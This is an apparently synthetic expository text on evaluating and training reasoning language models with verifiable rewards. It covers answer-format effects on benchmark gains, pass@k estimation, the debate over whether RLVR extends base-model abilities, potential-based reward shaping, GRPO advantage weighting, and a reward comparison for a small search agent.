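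As a further check, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the responses and report the answer each response committed to, without knowing which model had written it or which option was correct. A third language model settled their disagreements, and no person has checked the readings. Where the fixed extractor found an answer, the readings matched it 98.6% of the time. The language models also found answers that the extractor had missed, and these were more often correct in the trained models' responses. Based on the readings, the format share was 77%, with an interval of 70% to 85%. Lyu's preset test of whether the readings and the extractor agreed was inconclusive, but by either method's estimate, most of the reported gain is a change of format.

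The result comes from only four model pairs, all with about seven billion parameters and all from one family of releases, SimpleRL. Three Qwen pairs account for nearly all of the reported gain. Lyu also wrote the prompts and chose to score these tests with extractors that look first for a boxed answer, so the 82% does not estimate how much of SimpleRL's published gains came from format. Other published results could have the same problem. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results on subjects outside their training, 13 of which depended on extracting an answer from generated text.

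For a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with DAPO, the format share was only 2%, with an interval of −19% to 20%. The 32B base model already used a box in 99.2% of its outputs when the prompt asked for one, so training had little room to improve its formatting. This pair also differs from the others in size, training method and developer, and any of these differences could explain the result.

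In a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, training changed where the model put its answers, so the fixed extractor missed more of them. The score on 100 questions fell by 19 points with that extractor, even though accuracy on the extracted answers rose slightly, from 73.8% to 75.5%. The score with MATH's extractor did not change, because it could not extract either model's answers.

### Whether placing the answer is a skill

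One could object that a model should follow instructions about where to write its answer. The ARC-Challenge prompt included an instruction to put the answer in a box, and the base model often didn't. If another program has to process the output, an answer in the wrong place is as useless as a wrong answer. A developer who is building such a program and can't change how it finds answers should care about the full 30.6 points.

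But researchers usually cite these gains as evidence that training on mathematics improved a model's reasoning in other subjects. A gain that comes from the model putting its answer letter in a box isn't evidence of that, and an evaluator can get the same gain without any training by using a better extractor.

Some of the boxing seems to be a habit more than a response to instructions. When the prompt didn't ask for a box, the trained models in the four pairs still used a box in 54.8% of their outputs, although for two of the pairs a default system message did request it. The 32B base model nearly always used a box when asked, but only 1.1% of the time when not asked. It therefore had the skill the objection describes, using a box when asked and not otherwise, before reinforcement learning.

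The objection works better when a model gives no answer at all. In another of Lyu's pilots, on MMLU, the fixed extractor found an answer in 54.8% of the base model's outputs and 75.8% of the trained model's. Those answers were correct 55.8% and 56.7% of the time. The two overall scores are therefore

$$0.548 \times 0.558 = 30.6\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.758 \times 0.567 = 43.0\%.$$

If accuracy on the answers found had stayed at 55.8%, the score would still have risen by 11.7 of the 12.4 points, so most of the gain came from the model stating an answer more often. Users would notice this improvement, because a response without an answer doesn't help them. But it isn't evidence that the model knows more. An evaluator can help readers tell the two apart by reporting how often each model gives an answer.

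### One attempt or many

Even with a perfect extractor, the number of attempts per question can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose policy A always solves the same 60% of the questions and never solves the rest, while policy B has a 40% chance of solving any question on each attempt.

| Attempts ($k$) | A's pass@k | B's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
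| 8 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

A is better for someone who gets one answer, and B for someone who can try twice and recognise a correct answer. As $k$ grows, pass@k depends more and more on the hardest questions. If a model solves a question half the time, it will almost certainly succeed within 8 attempts, so allowing 256 adds almost nothing. If it solves a question 1% of the time, its chance of at least one success rises from 8% with 8 attempts to 92% with 256.

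To measure pass@k, an evaluator could draw $k$ answers and check whether any is correct, but this gives only a 0 or a 1 for each question. It's better to draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct answers, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the proportion of all possible sets of $k$ answers, chosen from the $n$, that contain only wrong ones. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and $k = 5$, 56 of the 252 possible sets contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252 = 0.78$. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true value. Substituting the observed success rate of 20% for $\rho$ in $1-(1-\rho)^k$ would give 0.67. This shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average whenever $k$ is greater than 1.

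When $k = n$, the estimator gives 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise, just as the simple method does. If an evaluator draws 256 answers per question and plots pass@k up to 256, the last point on the curve is therefore no more precise than the simple method's estimate. A more precise estimate would require more than 256 answers per question.

### Does RLVR extend what the base model can do?

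In 2025, pass@k became the main evidence in a dispute over what RLVR teaches. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but the base models usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$.

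Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but reduces the range of problems it can solve. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME24 contest at least once. Its RLVR-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this was checked on only two problems. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

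They also measured how the scores changed during training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

| Training step | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
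| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

By step 450, pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. On MATH-500, the trained model was five problems ahead of the base model at step 150 and four behind at step 450. These differences are too small to show much.

The results of Yue and colleagues do not fully support their claim that base models consistently score higher at large $k$. When they compared six training algorithms at $k = 256$, all six trained models scored higher than the base model on MATH-500, though by at most 1.2 points, and three matched or slightly beat it on the Omni-MATH test. The narrowing is clearest after long training on a small set of problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the test problems, so much of the late improvement did not carry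 over to new problems.

Answer format may also contribute to the pattern. A model that reaches the correct answer but puts it in the required place only half the time loses half its pass@1 score and almost none of its pass@256 score, since one well-placed answer in 256 is enough. Teaching it the format would produce a large gain at $k = 1$ and almost none at $k = 256$. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt and observed that the models' responses were often badly formatted, so some of the rise in pass@1 may come from better formatting.

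### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A large $k$ also rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would score 0.1% at $k = 1$ but 64% at $k = 1{,}024$. On a four-option multiple-choice test, it would reach 99% by $k = 16$.

For this reason, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. This metric counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought (CoT) and the final answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version, the same pair on which Lyu found almost no format gain. The trained model had the higher CoT-Pass@K at every $k$ up to 1,024.

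They also explain why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, $\beta$ the same probability for flawed reasoning, and $p_c$ the share of responses with correct reasoning. With large groups, the average GRPO advantage is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for correct reasoning and }\; \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for flawed reasoning},$$

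where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $p_c = 0.2$, these are about +0.97 and −0.24, so training favours correct reasoning on average. However, a response that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning still gets an advantage of about +1.18, the same as any other correct answer. The argument also doesn't show that the model learns to solve anything new, because it assumes that correct reasoning already appears among the model's responses.

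The experiment uses an 8-billion-parameter language model as a judge, whose reliability Wen and colleagues checked by hand. With 1,024 attempts, even rare errors matter. If a model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning 50 times and the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each attempt, the chance of at least one false success is 64%. Wen and colleagues report that base models produce more of these lucky answers, so this error would help the base model and can't explain the trained model's lead. The opposite error could explain it if the judge tends to reject sound reasoning that is too brief and the base model writes more of it.

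Guessing doesn't explain all of the earlier results either. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing every unit test by luck is very unlikely. But Wen and colleagues cite another team's model that kept its lead on a recent programming test at large $k$, so the programming results conflict too.

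Another reply is that the early experiments covered a single subject and stopped before the models had begun to explore. Wen and colleagues describe a team that suspected this and found new patterns of reasoning after RLVR, but also reported some loss in pass@k. Longer training can't be the whole remedy, because the loss grew with more steps in Yue and colleagues' run. A wider range of problems might help, and so might more attempts per problem. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of sampled answers from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, though the base model still scored higher in the end.

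### The evidence from 2026

Research in 2026 has made it less likely that the base model sets a strict upper limit on what the fine-tuned model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains.

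The newly solved problems are weak evidence on their own. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row, so it would solve some "unsolvable" problems in a second set of 256 attempts without any training. When the researchers limited training updates to the group of problems with the lowest success rate, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests, which is more convincing evidence.

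*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a similar sequence in a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. This suggests that training first enabled the model to solve new problems and then made it more reliable on them. Training might also have removed lucky guesses while adding real solutions, and pass@1024 alone can't distinguish lucky guesses from real solutions.

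In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested the related idea that reinforcement learning improves a model only by making its already likely outputs more likely. They trained some models with a reward for correct answers and others with a reward for text to which the base model assigned high probability. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 66.9% on MATH-500 at the end of training with the correctness reward. With the likelihood reward, it reached 63.5% at its best checkpoint but fell to 19.6% by the end. The correctness reward gave consistently better results with a newer model on harder contest problems.

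Confidence alone is a poor substitute for checking answers, but this doesn't refute Yue and colleagues' claim that the reward selects correct solutions from those the base model can already produce, including unlikely ones. Mittal and colleagues mainly compare pass@1, which can't show whether training expanded the range of problems the model can solve.

Other recent work still supports the view that RLVR has a limit. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without outside solutions, RLVR mainly changes how often a model produces solutions it could already produce. Liu (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. In it, a language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies, and training moves probability towards those that solve more problems on average.

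Suppose one strategy solves only the easier 80% of problems and a second solves only the other 20%. The base model chooses the first strategy 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. Training changes these proportions to 90% and 10%.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any rise in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If it is also true that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems, the base model must overtake the trained one at some $k$. The example also shows that a model can be overtaken without losing an ability. The trained model still solves the harder problems on 10% of attempts, and with enough attempts both curves approach 1.

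Liu's claim that the theorem settles the dispute is too strong, because the theorem assumes a fixed set of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem. This rules out the possibilities in dispute, which are that training teaches the model a new strategy or makes it better at carrying out an old one. Liu also shows that the trade-off can disappear if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. The theorem is a good explanation of how pass@k curves can cross, but it can't establish that RLVR never extends a model's range.

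Much of the gain in pass@1 seems to come from greater reliability on problems the base model could sometimes solve. RLVR can also make some new problems solvable in practice, especially early in training, but long training on a narrow set can put others out of reach. Whether a model "can" solve a problem always depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability.

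### Choosing k

Pass@1 is the right measure when a user gets one answer and can't easily check it, because a model that would have been right on its fifth attempt doesn't help that user. This is the case for most questions to a chatbot, and the same reasoning applies to any automatic system that acts on the first answer.

A larger $k$ suits a user who can easily recognise success. A programmer with good unit tests might let a model try eight times, so pass@8 would be the relevant measure. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that the usual training reward scores single attempts, even though people often evaluate and use models with several. A larger $k$ also suits tests of dangerous abilities, because pass@1 would understate the risk if an attacker could try a hundred times and see which attempt worked.

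Pass@k overstates performance when several answers are available but nobody can tell which is correct. The evaluator should then score the answer the system would select, for example by majority vote. Policy B, which is right 40% of the time, would do very well under majority voting if its wrong answers were all different, and very badly if they were all the same.

Developers can also use pass@k to decide which problems to train on. When GRPO samples eight answers per problem, pass@8 is the chance that at least one is correct. If none is correct, the model learns nothing from that problem.

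Supporting a claim about the limits of what a model can do requires measuring pass@$k$ at a large $k$, and preferably plotting the whole curve, because a single value of $k$ can favour either of the models being compared. It also requires a test that is hard to pass by guessing, such as programming with thorough unit tests or mathematics with a check of the reasoning.

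## What reward shaping changes in the training objective

Developers often add partial credit, a format bonus or a length penalty to the reward used in training. This reward shaping can change which policy earns the most reward, in which case even perfect training would produce a different model. It can also change how easily the algorithm finds a good policy. Developers often want to make learning easier without changing the goal, and a theorem from 1999 describes a kind of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged.

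### A bonus that changes the best policy

In 1998 two researchers reported trying to teach a simulated bicycle to reach a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it learned to circle its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, reduces the problem to four positions in a row, ending at a goal. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal adds 100, so the direct route of three moves scores 97. A bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal raises that score to 106. Moving back one position still loses 1 point, but moving forward again now gains 2, so each detour adds a point and the best policy is to go back and forth forever.

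Deducting 3 points for each move away from the goal fixes this. A detour then loses 4 points and gains 2, for a net loss of 2, the same as without any bonus. Every route to the goal scores 9 more points than it did originally, so the shortest is still the best.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of this remedy. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the bonus is

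$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes a reward $t$ steps in the future count $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. In the bicycle example, $\gamma$ is 1, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9.

The theorem is that adding this bonus never changes which policies are best. To see why, suppose a policy passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The discounted bonuses add up to

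$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches and the next step subtracts the same amount, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total reward changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy's actions. Every policy's score shifts equally, so their order stays the same. As Klassen points out, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

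A second proof, which Klassen sets out in full, also covers tasks without a fixed end. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected reward available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward $R$ plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

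$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\right)\right].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, so the values in that task are $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ shifts the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, so the best action does not change.

To apply this to a language model, we can follow Yang and colleagues and treat the question plus the tokens so far as the state and the next token as the action. With the usual discount factor of 1 and a final potential of zero, the shaped reward for a complete answer $y$ to question $x$ is $r(x,y) - \Phi(x)$.

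Suppose a developer sets the potential of a partial solution to its estimated chance of ending in a correct answer. The estimate is 0.4 for the bare question, 0.7 after a good first step and 0.1 after a mistake in the second, and the potential drops to 0 when the answer ends. The bonuses are the changes in potential, +0.3, −0.6 and −0.1, which add up to −0.4. Any other answer to the question would receive the same total.

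The final potential has to be the same for every answer. If a developer could set it separately for each answer, any bonus for a finished answer would fit the formula, even a bonus for wrong answers, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Without more knowledge of the task, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, may make a worse policy the best one. Other bonuses can still be harmless, but a developer needs a separate argument for each.

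Even a potential-based bonus guarantees nothing about performance on unseen questions. If several policies earn the same reward in training but behave differently elsewhere, as was possible in CoinRun, they still earn equal reward once the bonus is added. The bonus may affect which of them the algorithm finds, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that policy to do better or worse than the others on new questions.

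### Bonuses that depend on the answer

Format bonuses, length penalties and credit for shared words differ between answers to the same question, so the theorem doesn't cover them. A format bonus is harmless if the model can use the format without losing accuracy, because the best policy then earns both rewards. But if the format lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.65 and earns a bonus of 0.1, formatted answers get an average reward of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for unformatted ones, so training favours the less accurate policy.

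Credit for shared words can reward hedging. Suppose a question has two possible one-word answers, and the model has no way to tell which is right. If it names one, its expected score is 0.5 under both exact match and token-F1. If it names both, exact match gives 0, while token-F1 combines a precision of 1/2 with a recall of 1:

$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{2} + 1} = 0.67.$$

When two answers are equally likely, the best policy is to name one under exact match but both under token-F1. With ten equally likely answers, naming all ten gives an expected token-F1 of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for naming one.

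With two candidate answers, hedging raises the expected reward only if the more likely one has a probability below 2/3. On questions the model can answer with confidence, the same policy is best under both scoring rules. A model that has learned to hedge could therefore hedge rarely on easy questions and often on hard ones, and an in-distribution test of easy questions might not reveal this. Adding exact match to the reward can remove the incentive to hedge. In the example with two equally likely answers, it does so once exact match makes up more than a quarter of the reward.

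A length penalty creates a trade-off between accuracy and brevity. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and 2,000 extra tokens of reasoning raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.76. A penalty above $0.06/2{,}000 = 0.00003$ per token then gives the shorter answer a higher expected reward. This break-even penalty varies between questions. If the extra tokens raise accuracy from 0.98 to 0.99 on easy questions and from 0.20 to 0.50 on hard ones, the break-even penalties are 0.000005 and 0.00015. Training on easy questions alone with a penalty of 0.00003 would therefore favour short answers, and the model might also give short answers to hard questions, where longer reasoning would have helped.

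Yang and colleagues describe several other ways to control length, such as giving no reward to answers beyond a cutoff or applying a penalty only past a threshold. They also note that a discount factor below 1 would favour shorter answers, though developers have rarely tried it. The factor would have to be very close to 1, because even with $\gamma = 0.9999$, 2,000 extra tokens would reduce the longer answer's value from 0.76 to 0.62, well below 0.70.

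Some developers want a length penalty to change which policy is best, because long answers cost money and users may accept slightly lower accuracy for shorter ones. The penalty is then part of the goal, so the test should measure length as well as accuracy.

One could try to protect accuracy by making sure that every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, use a reward with this property, called T2T. It favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones:

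$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha\, s\, p & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ \alpha\, s\,(1-p) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is a length score from 0 to 1, $p$ is the share of correct answers in the group, and $\alpha < 1/2$ sets the strength of the shaping. A correct answer gets a reward of at least $1-\alpha$, and a wrong one gets at most $\alpha$.

This ordering doesn't guarantee that the more accurate policy earns more, because a model can decide how long to reason but can't simply decide to be correct. Take the earlier accuracies of 0.76 for long answers and 0.70 for short ones, with length scores of 1 and 0. In a large group with equal numbers of each, $p$ is 0.73. The long answers earn an average of

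$$0.76\,(1 - 0.73\alpha) + 0.24 \times 0.27\alpha = 0.76 - 0.49\alpha,$$

and the short ones earn 0.70. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the long answers average only 0.66, so the shaping favours the less accurate kind. On a question where the model usually fails, the same formula favours long answers, which is what its designers intended.

### How shaping affects learning

A potential-based bonus can't change the best policy, but it can make that policy easier or harder to find. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied algorithms that estimate each action's future reward and update the estimate with experience. For these algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the initial estimates. A poor potential can therefore slow learning badly. In a goal-reaching task, the time needed to find the goal may grow exponentially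 with the size of the task if the initial estimates are too low.

Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the highest expected reward available from each state. But finding it exactly requires solving the task, so designers have to approximate it. In one example, an agent must reach the opposite corner of a grid. It loses 1 point per step, and each move goes in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. The approximate potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight steps away has a potential of −10.

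Because GRPO usually gives a whole answer a single reward, a potential-based bonus adds the same $-\Phi(x)$ to every answer in the group and leaves the advantages unchanged. The algorithm could benefit from such a bonus only if it credited individual steps separately. A bonus affects standard GRPO only if it differs between answers to the same question, and the theorem doesn't cover such bonuses.

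Developers still use shaped rewards because exact match often gives GRPO nothing to learn from. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a group of five answers has a 77% chance of containing no correct one. Suppose the question is which of the Great Lakes is the largest, the reference answer is "Lake Superior", and the prompt includes an instruction to box the answer. The table shows five answers that all score 0 under exact match. The last two columns add a floor, a minimum reward of 0.1 for any boxed answer.

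| Answer | Exact match | Token-F1 | Advantage | Token-F1 with floor | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superior", in a box | 0 | 0.67 | +1.49 | 0.67 | +1.51 |
| "Lake Michigan", in a box | 0 | 0.50 | +0.92 | 0.50 | +0.87 |
| "Huron", in a box | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.10 | −0.66 |
| "Ontario", in a box | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.10 | −0.66 |
| No box | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | −1.05 |

Exact match produces no update. Under token-F1, the rewards have a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.29, and this variation gives the algorithm a training signal. The floor then gives the two well-formed wrong answers a different reward from the malformed one.

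Some of this new signal is useful. "Superior" is essentially correct, and making it more likely may bring the model closer to the full reference answer. But training would also make "Lake Michigan" more likely, because it shares the word "lake" with the reference. Partial credit helps only if rewarding partly matching answers tends to move the model towards correct ones, which a developer has to test by experiment.

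GRPO also gives small bonuses more influence than their size suggests, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the reward were exact match with the 0.1 floor, the four boxed answers would each get an advantage of +0.5 and the malformed one would get −2. A floor of 0.01 would give almost the same advantages.

This can invalidate the break-even calculation for length. Suppose a model is trained on 100 questions, and half the answers in each group have 1,000 tokens and half have 3,000. On 70 questions, every answer is correct. On 6, only the long answers are correct, and on the remaining 24, none are. Accuracy is again 0.70 for the short answers and 0.76 for the long ones. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, a third of the break-even level, the long answers have a higher average reward, 0.73 compared with 0.69.

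In 94 of the 100 groups, however, the rewards differ only because of length. GRPO scales up this small difference until the short answers have an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. In the other 6 groups, the advantages are reversed. Training therefore favours short answers overall, unless the model learns to recognise the 6 questions that need long ones. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would favour the long answers, as the average reward does. The RLOO algorithm works this way, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues cite a recent finding that it is competitive with GRPO.

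### Reshaping the advantages

A developer can leave the 0/1 reward for each answer unchanged and rescale the advantages instead, for example to give more weight to hard questions. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that rescaling amounts to maximising a different function of the success rate, which they call a surrogate reward.

Let $\nabla\rho$ be the change in the model's parameters that raises its success rate $\rho$ fastest. With many samples, making the correct answers more probable moves the parameters by $\nabla\rho/\rho$ on average, and making the wrong ones less probable moves them by $\nabla\rho/(1-\rho)$. If an algorithm gives both movements a weight of $\omega(\rho)$, the total is

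$$\omega(\rho)\left[\frac{\nabla\rho}{\rho} + \frac{\nabla\rho}{1-\rho}\right] = \frac{\omega(\rho)}{\rho(1-\rho)}\,\nabla\rho.$$

By the chain rule, this update maximises a function $F(\rho)$ whose derivative is $F'(\rho) = \omega(\rho)/[\rho(1-\rho)]$. For GRPO, $\omega(\rho) = \sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, so $F(\rho)$ is the $2\arcsin(\sqrt{\rho})$ given earlier.

The calculation also works in reverse. A developer can choose a surrogate $F$ and give each answer the advantage

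$$A_i = F'(\hat\rho)\,(r_i - \hat\rho),$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the share of correct answers in the group. To train for pass@k, the natural choice is $F(\rho) = 1-(1-\rho)^k$, whose derivative is $k(1-\rho)^{k-1}$. Take $k = 4$ and groups of eight. If two answers are correct, each of them gets an advantage of +1.27. If six are correct, each gets only +0.02, since four attempts would almost certainly include a success already.

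The next table compares several surrogates by the weight $\omega$ of a hard question ($\rho = 0.1$) relative to that of a question with $\rho = 0.5$. Here $\rho_8$ is pass@8 on the question.

| Training method | Surrogate reward | Relative weight of the hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | $\rho$ | 0.36 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin(\sqrt{\rho})$ | 0.60 |
| GRPO with advantages multiplied by $1-\hat\rho$ | $\arcsin(\sqrt{\rho}) + \sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$ | 1.08 |
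| Log-probability of a correct answer | $\log\rho$ | 1.8 |
| GRPO with advantages adjusted for pass@8 | $\tfrac{2}{8}\arcsin(\sqrt{\rho_8})$ | 2.8 |
| Pass@8 directly | $\rho_8$ | 22 |

Both pass@8 methods favour hard questions, but by very different amounts. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that multiplying by $1-\hat\rho$ has an effect equivalent to sampling training questions in proportion to $1-\hat\rho$, which the developers of the Kimi 1.5 model had already done.

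Whether GRPO favours easy or hard questions depends on the objective we compare it with. In the table, GRPO gives the hard question more weight than average reward does. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds that GRPO is biased towards easier questions, but its framework starts from the log-probability of a correct answer, which gives hard questions even more weight than GRPO does.

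Most of these surrogates rise with $\rho$, so a policy that answers every question correctly is best under all of those. A real model may be unable to do that, and the surrogates can then rank the available policies differently. Suppose policy A solves each of two questions half the time, while policy B solves one 95% of the time and the other 10% of the time. B has the higher average reward, 0.525 against 0.50, but A has the higher pass@8, about 1.00 against 0.78.

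A surrogate can even be highest when the model sometimes fails. Thrampoulidis and colleagues consider adding an uncertainty bonus, $\lambda H(\rho)$, to GRPO's surrogate, where $H(\rho)$ is the entropy of success and failure and is highest when $\rho$ is one half. Perfect accuracy still maximises the surrogate with $\lambda$ up to about 1.5, but with $\lambda = 2$ the maximum is at a success rate of about 76% on a question. They suggest that penalising a perfect fit in this way might reduce overfitting to the training questions, but the mathematics alone can't show that it would improve accuracy on new ones.

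The equivalence between advantages and surrogate rewards is exact only with very many answers per question and without GRPO's limit on the size of updates. In a group of eight answers, $\hat\rho$ is a noisy estimate, so the weights are noisy too. Rescaling the advantages also can't help with the Great Lakes example under exact match, because all five advantages are zero and a larger weight leaves them at zero. The developer would have to sample more answers, find easier questions or use a reward that distinguishes between wrong answers.

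## Experiments that vary the training reward and hold the test fixed

A partial-credit reward may help a model find correct answers, or it may only train the model to collect partial credit. To find out which happens on a given task, researchers can train copies of one model with different rewards and score every copy by exact match. If everything else is the same, including the data and the length of training, any difference in scores beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the reward.

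### Three rewards for a small search agent

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 0.8-billion-parameter model that could search a copy of Wikipedia before answering. They trained it with GRPO on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that need two to four facts in sequence. An invented example is "In which country was the composer of *Aida* born?", where the model has to find Verdi's name before it can look up his birthplace.

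The three rewards were exact match, token-F1, and token-F1 with a floor, which gives 0.1 to a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference. Each reward had three runs with different random seeds. The test was exact match on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks, of which only MuSiQue also supplied training questions. The table shows the best score each run reached in its first 180 training steps, the longest period all nine runs completed. All scores are percentages, averaged over the seven benchmarks.

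| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| Token-F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Token-F1 with floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |

Every run did much better than the untrained model, which scored 9.2%. The exact-match reward came last with every seed, even though the test was exact match. It also came last when Jayadas and colleagues scored the same models by token-F1, and when they accepted any answer that contained the reference. If the reward made no difference, exact match would come last with all three seeds 1 time in 27, but the chance that some reward would come last with all three is 1 in 9, so the ranking is only moderately strong evidence.

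The training charts would have given a different ranking. These are the highest values that the three runs with seed 44 reached during training.

| Training reward | Highest average reward | Highest exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| Token-F1 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| Token-F1 with floor | 0.358 | 20.5% |

The run with the floor had the highest reward and the lowest exact-match rate, because the floor gives some reward to well-formed wrong answers. Early in training, all three models gave exactly correct answers 4.5% to 4.8% of the time, but their average rewards were already 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113. The gap between average reward and exact-match rate depends on the reward used, so a developer can rank the models only by giving them all the same test.

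### Unfinished answers

Much of the difference in test scores came from attempts that never produced an answer. On the four benchmarks whose questions need several facts, the models trained with exact match ran out of turns or gave no readable answer in 22.8% of attempts, compared with 12.7% for token-F1 and 5.0% for token-F1 with the floor. When they did finish, the exact-match models were at least as accurate as the others. Among attempts that finished after two searches, they were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for token-F1 and 34.1% for token-F1 with the floor.

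If all three kinds of model were right in 35% of the attempts they finished, their scores would be about 27%, 31% and 33%, so unfinished attempts alone could produce a gap as large as the one Jayadas and colleagues found. The accuracies on finished attempts aren't strictly comparable, though, because when a model leaves more than a fifth of its attempts unfinished, those attempts may be on the hardest questions.

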